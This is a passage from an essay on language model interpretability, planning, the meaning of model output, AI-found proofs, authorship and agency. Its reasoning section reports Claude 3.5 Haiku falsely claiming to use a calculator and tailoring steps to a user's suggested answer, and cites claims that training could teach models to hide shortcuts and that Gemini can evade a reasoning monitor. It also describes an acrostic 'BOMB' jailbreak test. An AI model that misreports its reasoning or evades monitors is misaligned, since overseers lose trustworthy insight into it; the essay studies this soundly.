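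Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the second route a lookup table, since the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, as children do. The same features were also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959, the model used its 6-plus-9 features to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In a table of astronomical observations, the 6-plus-9 features helped predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

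The network stores "six plus nine ends in five" in any ordinary sense of the word. In these examples, the weights that encode the sum also carry it out whenever suitable input arrives, with no separate step to fetch it. A desktop computer, by contrast, copies a file from a disk to a processor, so the part that holds the data is separate from the part that acts on it. How the model uses the result depends on other features. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9", but other features respond to the unfinished multiplication, and the model answers 27.

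Stored associations also affect whether the model answers at all. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it couldn't find anyone by that name. The graph suggested that features for declining to answer are active by default in conversations with the assistant, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Activating the "known answer" features made the model name a sport for Batkin anyway. The same mechanism seems to explain why the model, without this intervention, credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote. Recognising his name weakened its tendency to decline, but it apparently hadn't retained enough to answer the question, so it gave a plausible title.

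### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word, which a model that produces one token at a time could do.

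When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and the earlier words changed to suit it. The word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, had depended partly on the planned ending. When they activated a "green" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "green", but the same change at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

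Researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the method missed some plans, or the model doesn't always make one. It doesn't plan every word. In another test, a user asked the model to join the initial letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The model assembled "BOMB" letter by letter, without any internal representation of the whole word. The features for a harmful request became strongly active only after the model had begun to write the instructions, and it finished its sentence before refusing to continue.

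### Planning in other models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted an early feature as planning only if it pointed towards a later word and suppressing it changed the next token, changed something in between, and removed the later word. No feature met these criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to produce that word, so it had improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one for the same line.

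The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required a comma after the list's name and then an instruction containing the number 1. Features for that "1" were active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

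In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". Choosing "an" requires some representation of the coming noun. Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the activation of these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

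Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with rhymes when they had the models complete 985 couplets and changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, and the wording before it changed as well. But the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old wording had, so the models represented the sound they needed in advance but mostly did not choose words that led to it.

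Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, make a broader claim, describing implicit planning as universal among the 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. This changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words before it. They also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the last word, and asked for a new last word. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words were leading towards that rhyme. In a similar experiment with questions, steering a model towards a different noun changed its choice between "a" and "an".

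Part of the disagreement is about where the researchers intervened. In most of these models, steering worked only on the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Changing that word's representation is rather like changing the prompt. A model with no plan could still use the altered word to produce the new rhyme when it reached the end of the next line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the rhyme word and the line break separately in models from three companies. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The probes did well on the largest models from all three companies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at each position with those from a run that called for a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model adopted the other run's rhyme when they replaced the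 activations in all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word (%) | Replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing a single layer there produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78, wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts). Maar and colleagues had independently found that steering at the line break worked well in the same model and in Gemma-2-9B, but not in the others. The remaining models evidently carried information about the rhyme at the line break without relying on it.

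Evidence that a model represents something is therefore weaker than evidence that the model uses it. *Before the Choice* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about continuations that a model could have chosen but didn't. Researchers can sometimes decode valid alternatives from the model's internal state. The model may have computed where each alternative leads. Or it may represent only the current situation, and the researchers' decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives from that.

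The models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so the results probably understate how much current models plan, but we can't determine the amount from a graph of Qwen-3.

### Whether written reasoning records the computation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same two parallel routes as before, and no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Its explanation resembles what people write about sums because it trained on people's explanations.

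Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, by contrast, can affect what follows. In one case Lindsey and colleagues studied, a problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model working it out from the square root of 64, matching its written steps. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

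In the third case, the user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 0.8 to arrive at 4, and it wrote 0.8. Suppressing the features for the user's 4 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. But in the square root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

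In the third case, the written steps helped produce the final answer, because the model multiplied the invented 0.8 by 5, but they misled the reader about where the 0.8 came from. A chain of reasoning can therefore be part of the computation and still misdescribe it. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the last may not notice.

Training could widen the gap. If developers penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it might learn to stop mentioning them but keep using them.

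Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. The blogger thezvi says in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the Google model of that name writes readable reasoning by default. When the model has an incentive to evade a monitor that checks its reasoning, it often can, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This fits the idea that models need written steps to solve hard problems and are less able to disguise their reasoning on them.

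If the shop asks its chatbot why it promised a refund, the chatbot generates more text. That explanation may be correct, but the model doesn't get it by consulting a record of the earlier computation. The saved prompt, the instructions and any tool results are better evidence, because the shop can change one of them, run the model again and see whether it still promises the refund.

### Planning, intention and accountability

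Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular later word or concept and shapes the preceding text so that it fits. The representation of "rabbit" in the carrot poem meets both conditions. Neither condition requires the model to want the word, to understand how it will affect a reader, or to be able to abandon the plan for a good reason. We normally expect at least some of these when a person intends something. None of the experiments tested for them, so the results don't show that models lack them, and a plan that lasts for one line of verse would be a poor test.

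Researchers cannot settle every question about accountability with an attribution graph. Suppose they traced the refund promise to a feature for agreeing with the customer, which was active before the reply began, and showed that suppressing it made the model refuse. They would have found another cause, inside the network, but they would not have established whether the shop should have tested the chatbot before customers used it. The graph might still matter to the developer's case if it revealed a general tendency to agree with customers, which ordinary testing would have caught before release.

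## Philosophical arguments about meaning: does a model only pass on what people wrote?

Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by combining two facts. Some scholars, who compare language models to libraries, would say it was still passing on what people wrote, because people supplied both facts and the language that connects them. If these scholars are right, a model can produce new sentences without being the source of their content.

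### Models as cultural technologies

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued since 2022 that language models are cultural technologies, tools like writing, print, libraries and internet search that let people use what others have found out. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who works with her, explains the reasoning in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* on the blog Programmable Mutter. Children discover causes that nobody told them about by exploring the world, while a model receives only text that people wrote after doing the exploring. Gopnik and her co-authors therefore expect models to be good at summarising and passing on knowledge but poor at making useful discoveries.

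*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) added markets and bureaucracies to the comparison. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can use without understanding the whole economy. On this account, models condense a huge amount of text, losing detail as Chiang's JPEG does, and let people rearrange it, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs.

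Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do this one day, but deny that large models do, or that bigger ones will. They think we see chatbots as agents because people have always put information into stories about characters, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their article, calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

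One premise of this argument has weakened since 2025. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets feedback from something other than people's prose. Its weights don't change, but it can find that an idea fails and try another.

### The difference from a "stochastic parrot"

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot". They meant that it strings together words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply any meaning they find in the result.

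People who hold this view agree with Gopnik that models have no intentions, but disagree with her about whether their output has meaning. The sentences in a library book have a meaning that the reader doesn't invent. If a model is like a library, its sentences can also mean what they appear to mean, so they can be true or false. Suppose a shop's chatbot writes, "You can return opened headphones within thirty days." On the parrot view, the customer has read a rule into a string of words, while on the library view, the sentence states a rule that is wrong for this shop.

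Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that models cannot understand language, partly because the models have not perceived the things that speakers refer to. But no living person has perceived Shakespeare either. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have held that we can refer to him because a chain of causes connects our use of his name, through teachers and their teachers, to the poet. The library view depends on a similar chain leading to a model's output.

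### From photocopies to new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald make the library comparison precise by defining bibliotechnism as the claim that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They also stipulate that only agents, or beings with such states, can give words meaning directly. So if bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's text must come from text that people wrote.

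They call the direct kind of meaning basic and the inherited kind derivative. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", that occurrence of the name has basic meaning. The same name in a printed copy has derivative meaning, because it refers to the poet only through its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise that connection, so if a loose page flew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident, the copies would still be about Shakespeare.

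A photocopier produces no new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald next consider simple models that choose each word based on the words before it. A model that uses the previous 999 words will in practice copy its training data, and its output is meaningful for the same reason a photocopy is. At the other extreme, a model could draw single words from its data at random, regardless of context. Each word would still be a copy, so "Shakespeare" would refer to Shakespeare. But if the model happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would be in that order only by luck. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

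A model that predicts each word from the one before it does slightly better. After training on "Shakespeare wrote plays" and "Einstein wrote papers", it would be as likely to produce "Einstein wrote plays" as "Einstein wrote papers", because it predicts the last word from "wrote" alone. Lederman and Mahowald think such a model's short phrases may be meaningful but its longer sentences probably aren't.

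Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is meaningful. The program has copied the name from one place and kept the structure of a sentence from another. They say that the program is causally sensitive to that structure. A rough test of this sensitivity is whether input with a feature reliably leads to output with that feature, and input without the feature reliably leads to output without it.

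Sensitivity to grammar wouldn't be enough to make a model's new sentences meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. They propose intelligibility instead. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language, so even a false sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" qualifies. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A model's new sentences can therefore inherit the meanings of their words from earlier uses and their coherence from the intelligibility of the training text.

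This is a good answer to the parrot claim, which fits the one-word model much better than a model that draws on its whole context and sometimes chooses words to suit a planned rhyme. The verdicts on the simple models are more debatable. Models that look back two, five or twenty words lie on a scale, and there is no obvious point where their sentences begin to mean something. But the argument doesn't need an exact threshold if current models are clearly past it. Developers now train models partly on text from other models, but this doesn't matter much, since a photocopy of a photocopy still gets its meaning from the original.

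A more serious limitation is that the argument is about meaning, not information. The words and structure of "Plato was born in 1564" come from the training data, but the claim may appear nowhere in it. A model could get all its meanings from people and still state something that no person had ever thought, so the argument doesn't by itself show that models create no new content.

### A new name for Robespierre

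Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. Starlight grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction, which ended the Reign of Terror.

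In a model's sentence "Marion Starlight died in 1794", the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. If a photocopy reads "Robespierre died in 1794", we can trace the name back to people who knew him. If we trace "Marion Starlight" back, we may find women called Marion and poems about starlight, but nobody who used the two words together for Robespierre. The model's sentence also seems to be about him, and seems true, even though its name lacks the chain that gave the photocopied name its reference.

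Their other example does not rely on a historical person at all. A model could draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and use those names to describe them. Nobody could have named the parts before, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

A bibliotechnist could look for a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. The raters in post-training might fill this role, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task about as well. The developers might fill it instead. The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings nobody has thought about, and a model's developers might have a similarly general intention. But suppose one team built a model for conversation, and another built an identical one only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the same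 output were meaningful from only one of them.

The user seems a more natural choice, because whoever typed the request presumably wanted the new name to stand for someone. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a random process could have produced the same prompt, with nobody intending anything, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. That case is so strange that a bibliotechnist could simply say the answer only seems to refer to him, like a sentence formed in sand by chance. Long jobs are harder to dismiss, because a model that spends hours writing a program may name hundreds of files and functions, and the user who gave it a twenty-word instruction had at most a vague wish that the names would work.

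Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that the meaning of generated text depends on the reader, specifically on what someone could come to know by interpreting it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising reply but object that it makes too many things meaningful. For example, if a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the English word "rain", people could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak would not be a word of English.

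Bibliotechnists could also try to explain how the name refers without appealing to an intention. Training data contains many passages in which people introduce names, such as "let's call her Anna", and a model has learned the pattern. The words that describe Marion Starlight all have inherited meanings, so the description could pick out Robespierre. The inherited practice of introducing names could then attach the name to whoever fits the description, even though the model did not inherit this particular name.

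This may be the best reply available, but it raises a problem about how names begin. On the standard theory, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people who introduce a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. Lederman and Mahowald point out that anyone who denies that models have intentions therefore needs a new account. They have some sympathy with a simpler option, which is to accept that most of a model's text is meaningful but deny that its new names are. On that view, "Marion Starlight died in 1794" would not be true, even though a reader who had solved the puzzle would probably say it was.

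### Beliefs as the best explanation

If models have intentions, the new names are easy to explain, because GPT-4 could have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models having intentions is a serious possibility under interpretationism, an established theory of mind that they trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them.

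A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground, because it predicts far more and we have no independent way of telling when an apple has that desire. But desires and beliefs are useful for explaining why a person buys coffee. If we suppose that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may come back tomorrow. Atomic physics might in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

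Lederman and Mahowald apply the same standard to machines. Treating ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as a lookup table explains its behaviour better and also predicts its mistakes. Language models are harder to explain that way. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history may go on to write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation would involve billions of weights, but we can predict most of this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor. The method can work even when the model makes things up. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

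If a model constantly contradicted itself, that would count against its having such beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models answer fairly consistently across 16 kinds of request. This strengthens the case that those models have beliefs, but only for people who already accept interpretationism, which many philosophers don't. Blockhead, the imaginary look-up machine, would behave exactly like a person, and nobody could predict its behavior by searching its database, so interpretationists seem committed to saying that it has beliefs. Anyone who finds that absurd will think that the process inside a system matters as well as its behavior.

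We also can't tell from good predictions whose beliefs we are predicting. Readers can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do from what he believes without supposing that the printed page believes anything. Someone who agrees with Farrell and colleagues about Peter Rabbit could likewise explain the success with Lu as a fact about a character in the text.

Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the new names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because on many theories rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs, and interpretationism doesn't require a believer to be conscious or intelligent. A system could have beliefs in this sense even if nobody could sensibly blame it for anything.

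### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics is a good place to test whether models create new content, because mathematicians keep track of what nobody has proved, though their records have gaps. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. According to an account on SoylentNews, GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed. This was useful work that can fairly be compared to a library search.

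Later results were of a different kind. Nature reported that in 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems with a strategy that surprised specialists. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), on 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers by AI agents, and the agents solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems the company had given them.

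On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator never moves its points out of it. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, every operator T has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector v that it only multiplies by a number:

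Tv = λv

The multiples of v then form an invariant line. This argument breaks down in infinitely many dimensions. Take the space ℓ², which consists of infinite sequences of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and an operator that shifts every sequence one place to the right:

(x_1, x_2, x_3, ...) → (0, x_1, x_2, ...)

This operator has no eigenvector, but it does have an invariant subspace, because sequences that begin with 0 still begin with 0 after the shift. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on such a space (one that never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor) has an invariant subspace. The subspace had to contain its own limits and could not be just the zero vector or the whole space.

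The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras recounts the history of the problem in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators have invariant subspaces, and Victor Lomonosov extended their result in 1973. Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces, but only in more general spaces than ℓ². In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator on spaces like ℓ² has an invariant subspace, then withdrew it because of a gap. Enflo posted a paper in 2023 that reached the same conclusion. The proof in Claude's paper reaches the opposite conclusion by constructing an operator on ℓ² that has no invariant subspace.

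While working on the proof, Claude drew on a recent OpenAI result about hyperinvariant subspaces, whose construction it read on 5 November. These subspaces are invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. An operator can lack them and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Its construction used projections that commute with the operator to keep the operator's blocks separate. But the range of any such projection is an invariant subspace, so that design could not settle the harder problem. Claude's construction instead joins copies of the same block through small perturbations. Claude had its proof by 14 November. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) adds that the accompanying version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has 3,640 lines, and that two further checking programs accepted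 the main theorems.

### Whether a new proof can be transmission

The model can't have copied this proof from its training data. A system that only passed on what mathematicians had written would have called the problem open, or perhaps repeated Enflo's answer, which is the opposite of Claude's.

A defender of the library view could reply that the ingredients were already in the literature. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen makes a similar observation about an OpenAI proof that extends a 2016 theorem of Yuen's. Yuen writes that the proof starts where the earlier paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in other areas probably knew collectively. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques. If that counts as transmission, Enflo and Read were transmitting too, and the word no longer distinguishes models from mathematicians.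 Saying that the theorem was always implicit in the axioms doesn't restore the distinction, because that is true of every theorem.

Gopnik's point about contact with the world matters little here, because finding out whether an operator has an invariant subspace requires no such contact, and a proof checker can reject a bad step without a person's help. Models may still be worse than children at discovering physical causes, which is the comparison she and her co-authors made. The proof refutes only the broader claim that such technologies cannot produce anything new.

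The comparison with markets holds up better than the one with libraries. A price can be new information that no single trader had, and Farrell and colleagues suggested that models might reveal connections that no individual human could see. Farrell also describes the work of Leif Weatherby, who thinks models produce culture without intention. On that view, there is no sharp line between discovering something and passing it on, so a new proof doesn't count against it. But both positions depart from the claim that a model only passes on what people wrote, because a technology that answers questions nobody could answer before does more than a library does when it lends books.

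Benjamin Collas argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that theorems and proofs are only the residue of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. If so, Claude's five pages contribute little until people understand them, which is another way to play down their novelty. Collas may be right about why mathematics is worth doing, but a proof that few people understand is still new.

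The proof doesn't show that Claude has beliefs. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, and we don't think it has a mind. The proof also doesn't refute the idea of derivative meaning, because "operator" and "subspace" have the meanings in Claude's paper that mathematicians gave them. Any symbol for the new operator is a new name for a new thing, but the definition fixes exactly what the symbol refers to, so it is an easier case for the library view than Marion Starlight.

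### Credit and blame in a library

If a library book describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, we blame the author, the publisher who failed to check it and perhaps a librarian who kept lending it after a warning, but not the shelves. If a model is a library, its authors are the people who wrote the training texts, its librarians are the developers who chose those texts and decided what to reward in post-training, and its publishers are the companies that present its output to the public.

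The library view works well when a model recites "The Tyger". Blake deserves the credit for the poem, and the developer is responsible for any copying. The view works less well for the false refund promise. People who wrote accurate refund policies for other shops did nothing wrong, and none of them wrote this promise. Since there is no author to blame, responsibility falls on the curators and publishers, here the developer and the shop. Under this view, companies therefore cannot blame the training data when a model writes something new and false.

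Credit is harder to assign because the contributions are small and numerous. Thousands of earlier applicants may have helped shape a cover letter, but nobody could credit each of them. Farrell and colleagues warn that the models' owners may take much of the benefit at the expense of the people who produced the information.

### Who signs an AI proof

Mathematicians, publishers and AI companies disagree about who should count as the author of mathematical work done with AI. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that a quarter of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use that month, up from 4 per cent in April. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

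Mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration describes authors as people who take credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness. It recommends that credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* quotes this recommendation. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, objects to that passage.

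OpenAI's paper on an Erdős problem about distances between points lists only the company as author. When a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the whole company deserved the credit. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), which describes the exchange, notes that most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because the tools cannot take responsibility for the work. Anthropic nevertheless named Claude as the author of the paper on invariant subspaces.

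The Leiden Declaration assigns credit and responsibility for a proof to the same people, as mathematicians traditionally have, but AI proofs can separate the two. If a model found the argument, a paper that named only its human checkers as authors would misrepresent how the argument was found. If the paper names only Claude, readers still need a person or company to correct it, withdraw it or respond to a complaint, because a model that found a proof may be unable to do any of those things on its own.

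Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, treats an author as the person who can answer for a text, even if they were not its only source. By that standard, someone could be the author of a proof they didn't discover, but only if they understood it. Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে* reports that several mathematicians say they cannot follow many of OpenAI's proofs. In the same article, the bioethicist David Resnik argues that people can't take moral responsibility for work they don't understand. Brian Earp, another bioethicist, suggests that at least one human should serve as a "certifying author" who checks and confirms the result.

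Proof checkers make part of that job easier, because they can verify every step of an argument that no person has fully grasped. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no program checked this for the invariant subspace paper. A person also has to confirm that the paper credits earlier work, which has already caused bitter disputes. An academic suggested that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, might have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this. In an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, a group of Fields medallists also complained that companies often announce solutions too quickly to cite others' relevant work.

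A paper could record the model's part in the discovery and separately name a certifying author. Readers would then know where the argument came from and whom to ask about a missing citation.

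## Philosophical arguments about agency: is a model that generates text an agent?

Most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility, yet the companies that make them sell them as agents. Both can be right if they mean different things by "agent". AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has a subjective point of view or bears moral responsibility, as Facal notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), a report on a symposium about these two uses. Philosophers typically expect more of an agent, but they disagree about how much.

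### What a bacterium does and a chatbot doesn't

Barandiaran and Almendros use a demanding definition that Barandiaran and two colleagues published in 2009. The colleagues had compared definitions from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology, and found a common idea: an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms. They turned this into three conditions, all of which an agent must meet:

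- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: this self-maintenance determines what is good or bad for the system.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and adjusts them to suit those norms.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It builds its own membrane and the chemical networks inside it, and would fall apart if it stopped. That makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. The bacterium improves its own situation by swimming towards the sugar and absorbing it. A hospital patient also benefits from a nurse's care, but the care comes from the nurse, so the patient isn't acting.

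On this account, an agent can meet these conditions through its habits as well as its metabolism, because a person's habits also form a network that keeps itself going. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph right, and the struggle helps keep her a philosopher. Her standards come from an identity she built by acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people build, power and repair it, and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. It is even hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which would run equally well with other software or none.

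Some argue that a language model fails the normativity condition for agency because nothing is at stake for it. Developers chose the error function that defined success in training, and a bad answer does the model no harm. They also point out that models can often find mistakes in their earlier output when asked, but don't notice them otherwise.

Their verdict on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A prompt starts the process, and the model responds without any standards of its own. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can change the situation it responds to next. Memory and tools strengthen this effect.

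The example of the bacterium makes the definition easy to grasp, but also makes it look more biological than it is. Habits can ground agency too, so software isn't ruled out merely because it has no cells. Barandiaran and Almendros accept this. Their argument is about how current models work, and they leave open the possibility that people may discover or build a digital form of agency.

### The interlocutor automaton

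If a model isn't an autonomous agent, we still need a way to describe what it does when it moves a dental appointment. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations from actions. Machines carry out operations, which are series of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end state. An action gets its purpose from the agent who performs it. They use "task" for anything that can be described either way. A receptionist who moves the appointment performs an action, and a model that sends the right requests to a calendar performs an operation, but both complete the same task. We can therefore check whether the appointment was moved without deciding whether the model is an agent.

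They make a similar distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. A washing machine is automatic, since nobody has to intervene between the rinse and the spin, but it doesn't set its own goals. A language model is automatic too, but people can give it a goal in ordinary language, and it can compare the result with the words of the request, at least to some extent. It can also write instructions for itself or another model.

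This is what they mean by an interlocutor automaton. The machine is an interlocutor in two senses, because it takes part in conversations and also acts as a go-between for its users and the huge body of text it was trained on. They also call it a "library-that-talks". The phrase resembles Gopnik and Farrell's library view, but this library can also take orders and send emails, which makes it very different from one that lends books.

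Barandiaran and Almendros call the model's behaviour "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded". People write recipes, apologies and project plans for reasons, and those reasons shape the order of the sentences. A model that learns this order can produce a sensible plan without caring about the outcome. Post-training then keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. They compare this to how a sign gets its meaning from the people who use it. When a model writes a plan and then follows it, the purpose borrowed from people also shapes its later output.

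The carrot poem fits this description. A representation of "rabbit" shaped the words that led up to it, and nothing in the experiment required the model to care how the line ended. But the description gets harder to defend as behaviour becomes more flexible. If a system tries another route whenever one is blocked, a critic can reasonably ask what a "real" purpose would add. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a living agent cares whether it succeeds. No experiment described so far measures whether a system cares, so this part of their case depends on their theory of life and mind.

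### When the machine joins in the intention

Barandiaran and Almendros are at least as interested in what models do to human agency as in whether models are agents. Some uses of a model resemble delegating to an assistant, and others resemble using a notebook, which extends a person's memory but contributes nothing of its own. They think that autocomplete, in which a model continually suggests the next words of an email or a program, fits neither pattern, and they call the result "midtended" agency because it falls midway between an intention formed inside someone's head and one that relies on passive external tools.

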